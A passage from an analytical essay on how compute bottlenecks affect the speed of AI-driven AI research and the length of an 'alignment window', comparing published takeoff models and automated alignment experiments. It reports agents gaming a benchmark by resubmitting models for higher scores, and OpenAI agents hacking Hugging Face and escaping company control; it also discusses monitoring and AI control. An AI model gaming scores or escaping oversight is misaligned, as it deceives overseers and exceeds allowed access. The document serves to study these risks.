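How long this limit lasts depends on whether AI acquires research judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments in which a researcher had chosen an unproductive direction and asked its models for a better next step. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But in 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong choice, the grader rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. The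 models may be useful for catching researchers' mistakes even while they can't yet replace good researchers.

AI may also be better at improving some parts of model training than others. Suppose two processes each take half of a training run's compute, and AI cuts the compute for one of them to almost nothing. The run becomes about twice as efficient, and further progress has to come from the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. In one Anthropic test, models speed up code that trains a small AI model. Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading this as a real training speed-up, because the result depends heavily on how inefficient the original code is.

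Alternatively, labour may have grown less than the code figures suggest. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argues this about the eightfold increase in merged code, though he notes that others at METR disagree. Suppose each piece of research requires a fixed amount of coding and a fixed amount of other work, and the other work originally took half of a researcher's time. Even instant coding could only double the amount of research, and the amount of code with it. For code to increase eightfold, the other work could originally have taken no more than an eighth of the time.

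More plausibly, engineers now produce code they would once have thought not worth the effort. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer who oversaw the work thought it would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic lists them as work that would not have happened without Claude, so they were not worth four years of a researcher's time. A commenter on Kwa's post described something similar in product development, where people can test more ideas because code is easier to produce, but good ideas turn up about as often as before.

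Finally, the gains may take time to appear. A model's score reflects research done months earlier, and most of the increase in work led by Claude happened between April and August 2026. METR's data include internal models that finished training between July and October, which shortens the delay but doesn't remove it. People also need time to reorganise their work around agents, much as Jones suggested factories adapt their methods over the years.

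These explanations can all be partly true, but better measurements could show which matters most.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | What more capable AI would change |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce experiment compute | Finished experiments wait longer for chips, and extra chips speed up teams more than extra agents do | Little, unless AI needs fewer or smaller experiments |
| Remaining human tasks | Work piles up at review and approval, and progress jumps when AI takes over one of these steps | A great deal, once AI can do those tasks well |
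| Code volume that overstates research | Merged code grows much faster than the number of improvements that reach the next model | Nothing directly, since the labour increase was smaller than it seemed |
| Delay | New models keep improving faster for months after AI labour stops growing | Further gains, also after a delay |

Companies could collect most of this from their own records. Waiting times for chips and for human review would be especially useful, because they would distinguish the two bottlenecks without the randomised trials that Cunningham and colleagues propose. The total speed-up can't distinguish them, because both produce the same slow response to extra labour.

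The next few models will also provide some evidence about whether there was a one-time jump or there is a loop in which each gain speeds up the next. Globaia cites writers at the publication Scheme who point out that METR's data fit both. If it was a jump, Anthropic's models should keep gaining about 29 points a year, or fewer if the jump came from a single large training run. If it is a loop, the yearly gain should keep rising. A steady 29 points would still be ambiguous, because either a shortage of experiment compute or a fixed set of human tasks could stop the loop.

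Human bottlenecks and a shortage of experiment compute would have opposite effects on the alignment window. Human bottlenecks disappear as AI learns to do the remaining work, so research could suddenly accelerate just as AI approached a dangerous level of capability. A compute shortage would get worse as AI labour grew.

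## How the disputed value changes the predicted window

A shortage of experiment compute would lengthen the alignment window. How much longer it gets depends on σ, but also on how quickly ideas get harder to find, how far apart the two ends of the window are, and whether companies keep getting more chips.

### A window worth three years of today's progress

Suppose the window closes once software is 27 times as efficient as when the window opened. Software has recently improved about threefold a year, so at that pace the window would last three years. Now suppose automation gives a company 100 times its present cognitive labour on the day the window opens, while its experiment compute stays the same. As software improves, the same chips run proportionally more AI workers.

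The growth equation from earlier sections then becomes

dA/dt = 1.1 × F(K, L), with K = 1 and L = 100 × A

A is software efficiency, which starts at 1, and time is in years. The factor of 1.1 matches today's pace, at which efficiency triples every year. F is the CES function with α = 0.5. The equation assumes that r is 1 (with φ = 0 and λ = 1), so each tripling of efficiency takes three times as much research as the one before.

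In the Cobb-Douglas case, F is the square root of 100A, or 10√A. The time needed to get from A = 1 to A = 27 is

∫ dA / (11√A) = (2/11) × (√27 − 1) ≈ 0.76 years

or about nine months. If σ is 0, the extra workers contribute nothing and F stays at 1, so the company needs 26/1.1, or about 24 years. The other values in the table come from solving the equation numerically.

| σ | ρ | Research input at the start, as a multiple of today's | Time for A to go from 1 to 3 | From 3 to 9 | From 9 to 27 | Whole window |
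|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 0.61 | 35 | 11 days | 11 days | 11 days | 5 weeks |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 7 weeks | 12 weeks | 5 months | 9 months |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 6.0 | 3 months | 7 months | 17 months | 2.3 years |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 3.9 | 5 months | 14 months | 3.3 years | 4.9 years |
| Near 0 | Very negative | 1 | 1.8 years | 5.5 years | 16 years | 24 years |

The values in the top and bottom rows are Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, which they derived from the same company spending data. The window in the example is five weeks or 24 years, depending on how they measure compute. The other disagreements are smaller. Davidson's preferred range for ρ, −0.2 to 0, gives a window of nine months to 2.3 years, and the value that Erdil and Barnett borrowed from manufacturing gives about five years.

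These are illustrations, not forecasts. Nobody knows whether the real distance is a 27-fold gain, and AI labour will arrive gradually, as it has at Anthropic, rather than all on one day.

In the example, a company with 100 times the labour could need 24 years for three years' worth of progress because its number of chips stops growing, and at σ = 0 extra labour can't compensate. Today's threefold yearly gain depends on companies adding both staff and chips every year, which makes up for ideas getting harder to find.

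Complementarity slows progress most near the end of the window. Compared with the Cobb-Douglas case, a ρ of −0.4 makes the first tripling take about three times as long and the last one about eight times as long. Forethought sees a good chance that compute bottlenecks would not slow a software intelligence explosion until its late stages. The example is partly consistent with this, although the bottleneck already adds several months at the start. At ρ = −0.4, the last tripling takes up two thirds of the window. That would be good for alignment because the company would spend most of the available time with its most capable AI researchers, though these would also be the closest to being dangerous.

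The number of AI workers a company could initially run matters much less when compute is the bottleneck (ρ = −0.4). If automation multiplied labour by 1,000 rather than 10, the window would shrink from 2.4 years to three months in the Cobb-Douglas case, but only from 6.1 years to 4.4 years at ρ = −0.4.

### Diminishing returns and the distance to cover

The window in the example lasts nearly five years mainly because ideas keep getting harder to find while research input stays almost constant. A low speed ceiling alone does not make the window long. At ρ = −0.4 the ceiling is 5.7 times today's pace, and a company that sustained that pace would make three years' worth of progress in just over six months.

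The next table changes one assumption at a time, again with fixed compute.

| Assumption changed | σ = 2.58 | σ = 1 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 | σ near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 weeks | 9 months | 2.3 years | 4.9 years | 24 years |
| Ideas don't get harder to find (φ = 1) | 9 days | 8 weeks | 4 months | 8 months | 3 years |
| Researchers duplicate more work (λ = 0.5, φ = 0.5) | 6 months | 1.5 years | 2.4 years | 3.5 years | 7.6 years |
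| Window spans a 9-fold gain | 3 weeks | 4 months | 10 months | 1.6 years | 7.3 years |
| Window spans a 243-fold gain | 8 weeks | 2.7 years | 15 years | 42 years | 220 years |

If ideas don't get harder to find, the window at ρ = −0.4 lasts only eight months. (It is longer than six months because research takes time to approach the ceiling.) So the argument for a window of several years depends on both a low ceiling and strong diminishing returns.

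This is a problem for the view that near-frontier experiments are the scarce input. If the number of such experiments has stayed about level for a decade, steady software progress requires, as calculated earlier, a φ of at least 0.92 at ρ = −0.4. The window in the example then shrinks from 4.9 years to about nine months. With σ at 0, research input would not have grown in that decade, so φ would have to be 1 and the window would shrink from 24 years to three. People who hold this view can defend a longer window only by arguing that past progress came from something other than research input, such as larger training runs, or that diminishing returns will soon get worse.

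Duplicated work narrows the range of predicted windows. Setting both λ and φ to 0.5 keeps r at 1, but the window at σ = 2.58 grows from five weeks to six months because the extra workers partly repeat one another's work. At σ = 0, the window shrinks from 24 years to under eight because the difficulty of finding new ideas rises more slowly. Forecasters who agree on r and σ can therefore disagree about the window by a factor of three or more.

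The amount of progress needed to reach the end of the window affects its length most when inputs are complements. At σ = 2.58, raising the required gain from 9-fold to 243-fold (from two to five years of today's progress) lengthens the window from three weeks to eight. At ρ = −0.4, the same increase lengthens it from 1.6 years to 42. Figures that large mean only that the company could not reach the end of the window through software alone within any useful planning period, and that dangerous AI would have to wait for more hardware.

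### What more chips would change

Compute will probably not stay fixed. If experiment compute in the example grew 3.3-fold a year, the estimated growth rate cited earlier for the world's stock of AI chips, the window at ρ = −0.4 would shrink from 4.9 years to 1.7. The table gives window lengths in years for this case and for one with half the continuous growth rate, or 1.8-fold growth a year.

| Growth of experiment compute | σ = 1 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 | σ near 0 |
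|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 24 |
| 1.8-fold a year | 0.69 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| 3.3-fold a year | 0.63 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

The disputed value matters much less when compute is growing. With fixed compute, the window at σ near 0 is about 31 times as long as in the Cobb-Douglas case, but with 3.3-fold growth it is about 4.5 times as long. At ρ = −0.4, compute grows about sevenfold by the end of the window, so the ratio of labour to compute rises from 100 to about 370 instead of 2,700.

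The same effect appears in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Its model combines labour and compute with a σ of 1 and assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly. (At a steady 2.6-fold a year, the window in the worked example would last about 1.9 years at ρ = −0.4.) Labour's share of research input ranges from 12% to 35% across the simulations, but this barely changes the date at which AI automates 99% of AI R&D.

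Thomas Kwa, who built the model, attributes this to the rapid growth of both labour and compute. He also notes that the ratio of effective labour to compute changes by only 10 to 100 times over the period, so replacing the Cobb-Douglas function with one in which the inputs are slight complements would make little difference. This is a good reason to expect the dispute about σ to have little effect on when automation arrives. It is weaker evidence about the length of the window, because METR assumes that AI never automates research completely. Kwa warns that progress after full automation could be faster than his model predicts if superhuman research judgement makes AI development much more efficient.

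#### When more chips don't buy more useful experiments

Growing compute helps much less if near-frontier experiments are the scarce input, because the compute they need rises with the size of the largest training run. Davidson and Houlden (2025) write in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that rising compute has let companies run more and more experiments the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, but not more experiments close in size to the best current models.

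If the largest run grows as fast as the company's chips, software in the example improves as slowly as if compute were fixed. At ρ = −0.4 and r = 1, the 27-fold gain would take 4.9 years even with 3.3-fold growth in chips. The company could avoid this by keeping its largest run at the same size and using all the additional chips for experiments, which would bring the time back to 1.7 years. But it would have to go without larger models for that period, and its competitors might still train them.

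Larger training runs also make models more capable directly, so slow software research does not guarantee a long window. If the window spanned a 27-fold gain in effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency), and training runs grew 3.3-fold a year, the company would reach the end in about 14 months at ρ = −0.4, even with the number of near-frontier experiments held constant. Part of the reduction comes from using a smaller target, since companies would achieve a 27-fold gain in effective compute in 17 months at today's combined pace of growth in training compute and software efficiency. Still, anyone who expects scarce experiments to make the window last several years also has to explain what happens to training runs during that time.

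#### A slowdown in compute growth

The supply of chips may also grow more slowly in future because of limits on money, electricity or manufacturing, or because of government restrictions. In the example, halving the growth rate lengthens the window by about eight months at ρ = −0.4, but by less than a month in the Cobb-Douglas case. At σ = 2.58, the window ends before a change in growth rates could have any effect. Slowing the supply of chips therefore lengthens the window most if the compute bottleneck is real.

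Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, study what a slowdown would do if experiment compute were the only input to software progress. They measure capability by METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI agent completes half the time. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and software improves according to

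dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is experiment compute, and β, which equals 1 − φ, describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Labour does not appear. After an adjustment period estimated at months, software grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute. If experiment and training compute grow together, the time horizon has to grow in proportion to compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the time horizon. When human researchers are added with a σ of 1, the reduction is still about 45%.

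They applied this to a compute forecast by OpenAI in which growth slows from about 2028. AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

The theory implies that the time horizon should rise in a straight line with training compute when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found a good fit over about four orders of magnitude of compute, with some flattening at the top. They don't consider this decisive, and it doesn't test whether labour can replace experiments, because the models within each family used the same algorithms. Their conclusion depends on an assumption that rules out a software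 intelligence explosion. Their dates also come from the 2019–2025 trend, in which the time horizon doubled every seven months, but by December 2025 AI Futures Project was describing a doubling time of about four months for more recent models.

### How published simulations treat compute limits

Several research groups have simulated how fast AI would progress once it could do much of the research. Their main results are hard to compare because the simulations start and end at different levels of capability. It is easier to compare how they model the limits that compute puts on research.

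#### Davidson's 2023 model

The oldest of these is the compute-centric model that Davidson built for Open Philanthropy in 2023. It forecasts the time between AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that can automate all of them. These points roughly match the two ends of the alignment window, because Davidson thought AI at the upper level could very likely disempower humanity if it wanted to.

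Davidson expected AI to need about 10,000 times as much effective compute at the upper level as at the lower one, with anything from 10 times to 100 million times seeming plausible. Effective compute in the largest training run is the product of software efficiency, computation per dollar, and spending. In a simple version of the model, effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, so that 10,000-fold increase takes eight years. Including additional bottlenecks on human investment raised his best guess to 12 years, and including AI's contribution to research then reduced it to five.

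The full model uses a CES function over tasks. As AI automates more of them, the tasks it can't do hold back the rest, much like the remaining human tasks in the previous section. Across simulations with different assumptions, the median time is about three years, and the middle 80% of results run from 0.8 to 12.5 years. This range combines uncertainty about compute, automation and diminishing returns, so it does not isolate the effect of a compute bottleneck. The model also includes growing investment in chips, unlike the later work on software alone.

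The model is now mainly of historical interest. It predicted that AI would be able to do all cognitive tasks in the early 2040s, but compute and software have both advanced faster than Davidson assumed. AI Futures Project reports that updating the model with newer data moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

#### Davidson and Houlden's model

Davidson and Houlden start their simulation later, when AI can fully automate AI research, and hold compute constant from then on. They assume a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weight on labour and compute, so there is no speed ceiling. They also assume that duplicated work reduces the effect of additional researchers (λ = 0.6). Compute limits affect the simulation in two other ways.

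One is the initial speed-up, meaning how much faster software improves immediately after full automation. They use the scenario from Forethought's interviews, with 30 copies of each researcher thinking 30 times as fast. Their production function on its own gives a speed-up of about 15 times:

30^0.3 × 30^0.5 ≈ 2.8 × 5.5 ≈ 15

The exponent is lower for the number of copies because copies duplicate one another's work and faster thinking does not. Surveys of AI researchers, some of which already take scarce compute into account, gave estimates of 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a more cautious range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. The value of ρ from manufacturing would give a speed-up of about 4.8 with 900 times the labour, which falls within this range. But research would already be close to its ceiling under that value, while in their simulation it can keep accelerating.

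Compute limits also reduce their estimate of the returns to software research. They multiply r by labour's share of research input before reporting it, so their median of 1.2 corresponds to an r of 2.4 as defined in earlier sections. They started from data on computer vision and reached 4 after counting better capabilities and improvements made after the main training. They then lowered it to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, and to 1.7 because a fixed stock of hardware would leave no new scales at which researchers could find easy improvements. They finally lowered it to 1.2 to allow for returns getting worse as software approaches its limits. Each step involves a good deal of guesswork.

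With constant compute, their simulation gives about a 60% chance that software progress alone would fit more than three years of overall AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. They assume that software has contributed half of recent progress, so three years of overall progress equals six years of software progress.

Doubling the initial speed-up halves the time that a given amount of software progress takes. In their equations, with median values for the other inputs, three years' worth of software progress takes about 16 months if the initial speed-up is 2, four months if it is 8, and one month if it is 32. The returns to research (r) have an even larger effect. With a speed-up of 8, the same progress takes nearly six years at the bottom of their range for r (0.4) and just over two months at the top (3.6). Removing only the two reductions for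 scarce compute shortens the four months to about two and a half.

They also tested a version in which companies have to train each new generation of models from scratch. Training time would otherwise become a bottleneck as progress accelerated, so companies use one doubling of efficiency to halve training time each time the pace of software progress doubles. Progress then accelerates more slowly, but their broad conclusion about compressing years of progress stays the same.

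#### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model combines coding labour and experiment compute in a CES function. Its median ρ is about −0.15, which makes the two inputs slight complements, though the plausible range includes 0. In the worked example, this value gives a window of about 1.8 years with fixed compute. But the model then multiplies the function's output by research taste, so better taste can raise progress above the ceiling on coding.

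The height of that ceiling is very uncertain. The modellers' 90% range for the speed of research with unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to about 200 times today's, which covers most of the disagreement between Davidson and his critics. According to the AI Futures Project, including experiment compute in the model moved the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder back by about a year. This shifts when the window might begin, not how long it lasts.

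Eli Lifland's version of the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of full coding automation and a 43% chance that it arrives within three years. In the median simulation, progress from better taste alone slows, with each doubling taking 20% longer than the last, but in 38% of simulations it accelerates. Outcomes are less extreme than in the group's earlier model because growing compute keeps progress going even where the feedback from taste is too weak to sustain itself.

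Lifland thinks the true chance of reaching superintelligence within three years is higher, about 60%. One main reason is that companies with abundant labour could move to research that needs fewer experiments, a shift the model leaves out. Davidson expects this same shift to raise σ over time. The other main reason is that AI could speed up chip design and production.

Simulations with a modified version of the model show what a large cut in compute would do. If a company lost 90% of the compute it uses for experiments, AI workers and final training runs, takeoff would take about six times as long, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. The slowdown is less than tenfold partly because the company still has the models it has already trained and can keep improving its software. A simple equation gives the intuition. Let N be the slowdown, and let c be the factor by which research effort falls at a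 given level of capability. The slower company takes N times as long to reach that level with a tenth of the training compute, so by then it needs 10/N times as much software efficiency. This makes further improvements harder to find by a factor of (10/N)^β:

N = c × (10/N)^β

If research effort falls to a quarter (c = 4) and β is 1, N is about 6.3. If ideas did not get harder to find (β = 0), the slowdown would only match the fourfold drop in research effort.

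In August 2026, AI Futures Project also began to simulate the leading company's training run, because a better algorithm has no effect until the company has used compute to train a model with it. This change made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Even a perfect substitute for experiments would not remove the need for training compute. The group's forecasts now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so pauses and regulation could make the real window longer.

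| Simulation | How labour and compute combine | What represents compute limits | Effect on the time AI progress takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model | CES function over tasks, with growing investment in chips | Effective compute needed, and how fast it can grow | Median of 3 years; 0.8 to 12.5 years when all inputs vary together |
| Davidson and Houlden | Cobb-Douglas, with fixed compute | Initial speed-up of 2 to 32, and lower returns to research | Doubling the initial speed-up halves the time |
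| AI Futures Model | CES function with ρ of about −0.15, multiplied by research taste, with growing compute | ρ, the speed of research with unlimited coding labour, and the training run | About six times as long with a tenth of the compute |

Davidson and Houlden's choice of σ = 1 and the AI Futures Model's median are both at the optimistic end of the disputed range for how well labour can replace experiments. Their short takeoffs are poor evidence against the compute bottleneck Erdil and Barnett describe, because the modellers largely assumed there was none. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model has the opposite problem, since it predicts long delays because it leaves out AI labour altogether. A more informative test would be to run one simulation with ρ at −0.4, −0.2 and 0, recalibrating the returns to research each time so that the model still reproduces past progress, and keeping all other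 inputs the same.

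## Whether alignment research would face the same shortage of compute

The simulations in the previous section track how fast AI becomes more capable, not how much alignment research gets done in the meantime. Most of the dispute over σ leaves this out too. Forethought's speed ceiling applies to software progress, Whitfill and Wu ask whether that progress would run away, and Erdil and Barnett were mainly arguing about where AI's economic value will come from. For any of these arguments to imply a safer outcome, scarce compute has to slow capability research more than it slows alignment research.

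That step is an inference, and people who make it openly mostly do so in forum posts and comments. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* describes a possible future in which capability progress depends on massive increases in compute, so additional AI labour barely speeds it up, while the same labour solves central problems in alignment first. A commenter on Michael Dickens's essay *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?* also suggests that alignment research might speed up more than capability research because compute bottlenecks slow capability research more. Neither the post nor the comment calculates how large the advantage would be.

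In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says that developers stay safe either by extending, fast enough, the range of AI systems they can handle, or by holding back the capability frontier. A compute shortage holds back the frontier, but it could also slow the work that extends the safe range.

### The same bottleneck or a weaker one

In the worked example from the previous section, a company has 100 times today's labour and fixed experiment compute, and the window closes after a 27-fold gain in software efficiency. Suppose alignment research combines labour and experiments in exactly the same way as capability research. Its pace is then also F times today's, and because dA/dt = 1.1 × F, the total amount of alignment research done before the window closes is

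∫ F dt = ∫ dA/1.1 = 26/1.1 ≈ 24 years' worth at today's pace

σ has dropped out of the result. The company completes 24 years' worth of alignment research whether the window lasts five weeks or 24 years, because anything that delays dangerous AI delays alignment in the same proportion.

Suppose alignment research needs no experiments and its pace grows with the square root of the number of AI workers, because they partly duplicate one another's work.

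| Elasticity in capability research | Alignment research done if it has the same bottleneck | Alignment research done if it needs only labour |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 | 24 years' worth | 24 years' worth |
| ρ = −0.2 | 24 | 77 |
| ρ = −0.4 | 24 | 171 |
| σ near 0 | 24 | 844 |

The two columns agree at σ = 1 because capability research then also grows with the square root of labour. At ρ = −0.4, the compute shortage lets the company do seven times as much alignment research before the window closes, but only if that research doesn't need the scarce compute. If alignment research needed more compute than capability research, and extra labour could not speed it up at all, the company would complete 4.9 years' worth.

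Calendar time has some value even when both kinds of research slow down together. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, disputes forecasts that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. It argues that progress depends mainly on building institutional capacity, and that smarter AI does not remove the structural barriers to building it. If that is right, a window of several years would help a great deal, because institutions take time to build no matter how many AI workers a company has.

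### What each kind of work uses

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* gives the most systematic comparison of compute needs. It scores ten research areas from 1 to 10 on seven factors, combining the author's judgement with ratings from three AI models. A high score on the compute factor means that extra labour would help a lot and chips are not the main constraint.

| Research area | Score for compute | Overall score for ease of speeding up |
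|---|---|---|
| Alignment theory | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| AI control | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Interpretability | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| Scalable oversight | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| Agent scaffolding | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| Training and inference efficiency | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| Post-training methods | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Data generation | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Pretraining algorithms | 2.1 | 5.4 |

The first five areas count as safety research and the other five as capability research. Safety averages 8.1 on compute and capability averages 4.5. The author still forecasts that automation will speed up most capability research first, because capability researchers get clearer feedback on whether an idea worked and rely more on engineering than on new insight. The result is sensitive to the weights. Compute and feedback quality already share the highest weight, but slightly more than doubling the weight on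 compute would put safety ahead. The author spent about a week on the exercise and asks readers to take the conclusions lightly.

Theoretical research uses the least compute. A commenter on Dickens's essay thinks theory alone could in principle solve a large part of alignment, and that this would be much harder for capabilities. Dickens replied that this contradicts the companies' plans, since Anthropic says it needs frontier systems to do safety research on them.

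Theory is also the hardest kind of work to check. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith expects people to evaluate empirical alignment research about as well as they evaluate ordinary science, but conceptual research is tested mainly by people thinking about it, which is a much weaker test. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research could produce a convincing safety case with serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, even if no AI system sabotages the work. The 171 years' worth of labour-only research in the example could therefore be much less useful than it sounds. Carlsmith hopes that automated empirical research can help automate the rest of alignment research, but that would bring back some of the need for experiments.

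**Interpretability**, the study of what happens inside a neural network, usually starts from a finished model, so researchers don't need compute to train it. How much compute they do need depends on how complete an explanation they want. Another commenter on Dickens's essay quotes Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which extracted "features" (internal patterns that correspond to concepts) from the Claude 3 Sonnet model. Anthropic's researchers thought they had probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than the model contains, and that finding them all with their methods would take much more compute than training the model had.

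**Scalable oversight** means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Some of its methods improve with compute, and *The Sweet Lesson* recommends such methods for safety research in general. For example, a larger reward model, the network that scores a model's answers during training, drifts less from the true goal when the model being trained stays the same size. Improving with compute is an advantage if compute is plentiful, but in a shortage, better oversight would compete directly with capability experiments for chips.

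For **evaluations**, the length of the tests matters most. One commenter on the ten-area forecast argued that long tasks will hold back capability research more, because once AI systems can do most week-long tasks, it takes a long time to find out whether a new version is better, while many safety tests use short tasks as stand-ins. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, expect the opposite for harder alignment failures, which may appear only when agents work for days and could take many long runs to observe. Anthropic has also found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents do, so testing one model in a short conversation may not be enough.

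### Automated alignment experiments

Within alignment research, compute use is best documented for changes to training, because AI agents have already done some of this work. In March 2026, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton) presented an agent that, with little human help, fine-tunes models to reduce safety failures such as political bias.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the more open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. This stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 agent-hours in total.

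The project cost about $18,000 for the agents and their experiments. It was cheap because the models had only 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, so each fine-tuning run took less than two hours. But when Wen and colleagues tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they used the method badly and that a better version might work. Still, alignment research may need some near-frontier experiments too.

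Chen and colleagues ran the broadest test so far, covering ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). For each failure, they picked an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters and had five Claude Opus 4.8 agents work on the problem for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature and the other agents' results, write a short paper describing a new method, and train the model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

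The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also held for models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In an audit where another AI system invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, the improved models did better in almost every case.

For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents found something better than the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, against 20% for the human ideas, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. The comparison favors the agents because people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

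The improvements came with lower scores for following instructions, which fell for all ten failures and by 9.5 to 12 points for half of them. The check on general abilities was too coarse to catch this drop. Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 methods, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods whose results they report involved cheating.

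If every method used its full half hour, the 1,601 methods took about 800 chip-hours of training. That is about one ten-thousandth of the GPU-hours that went into OLMo 3. The 800 chip-hours don't include the evaluations or the chips that ran the agents. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the human researchers.

Agents also improved larger models. Twelve agents spent a week on a model with 32 billion parameters and another twelve on one with 72 billion, and reduced all ten failures together. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. It tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours and raised the model's audit score to 65%, close to the released model's 72%, using only about 2,400 examples. This is encouraging for the hope that each generation of AI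 can help align the next, but the test covered only those ten failures, and nobody checked whether the improvement would last through extensive further training.

So this type of alignment research currently needs much more labour than compute. Wen and colleagues say that people's time is the main constraint on alignment today, and that automation will move the constraint to designing good tests. Chen and colleagues warn that experiments may not stay this quick. An agent can try hundreds of ideas when each training run takes half an hour, but not when the failures it is studying take days to emerge. In that case alignment could improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. They suggest training AI systems to predict which experiments will succeed, so that researchers run only the most promising ones. This would substitute labour for compute in the sense of σ, but nobody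 knows whether it would work better for alignment than for capability.

### How much compute goes to safety

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* breaks down the company's research compute. Safety work took about 6% of the total in the week of 13–20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research and development took about 12%. If that 12% mostly represents the cost of running AI workers, it is far below the half or more of research spending that Cunningham and colleagues' calibration requires for self-sustaining progress.

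The 6% figure covers a single week, which may not be typical, and safety work includes more than alignment research. Still, 6% of the $4.1 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on research and development compute in 2025 would be about $246 million, enough for more than 13,000 projects like the one by Wen and colleagues. At present, chips probably don't limit automated alignment research on small models. The same budget would pay for far fewer experiments if the important tests required training or running frontier models for long periods.

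OpenAI has made a larger promise, to give at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, restated that commitment in August 2024, as Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* (2024) reports. A departing employee had earlier complained that safety was taking second place to "shiny products". The promise covers safety across the whole company, so alignment research could get a much smaller share even if OpenAI kept the promise.

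Some safety compute goes to monitoring rather than research. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to compute use, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. If that overhead applied to all of a company's work, the same chips would do about 17% less other work. That would lengthen the window slightly by slowing capability research, but it would also slow alignment experiments.

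### Danger that does not wait for better software

A slowdown in software progress gives little protection if existing systems are already dangerous. OpenAI's agents needed no further algorithmic advance to hack the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, or to escape the company's control on the several other occasions that WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports.

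These incidents show that the end of the window depends on how companies use AI as well as on how capable it is. They were recoverable, so they aren't evidence that the window has already closed. A compute bottleneck could encourage riskier use. If more AI workers add little to research, a company can earn more by using them elsewhere, with access to more systems. As the supply of chips grows, the company could run more of these workers even if its software didn't improve.

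A longer window would still help with some of this. Once researchers can measure a failure, agents may be able to reduce it within days, as they did for Chen and colleagues. Accidents also give people reasons to act while there is time. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about the dangers of AI, thinks that warning shots such as the Hugging Face attack have made it more viable for American laboratories to agree to slow down. A longer window would help less with failures that are rare, or too minor in today's models for anyone to have built a test, because the agents would have nothing to optimise.

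### Whether companies would use the time for alignment

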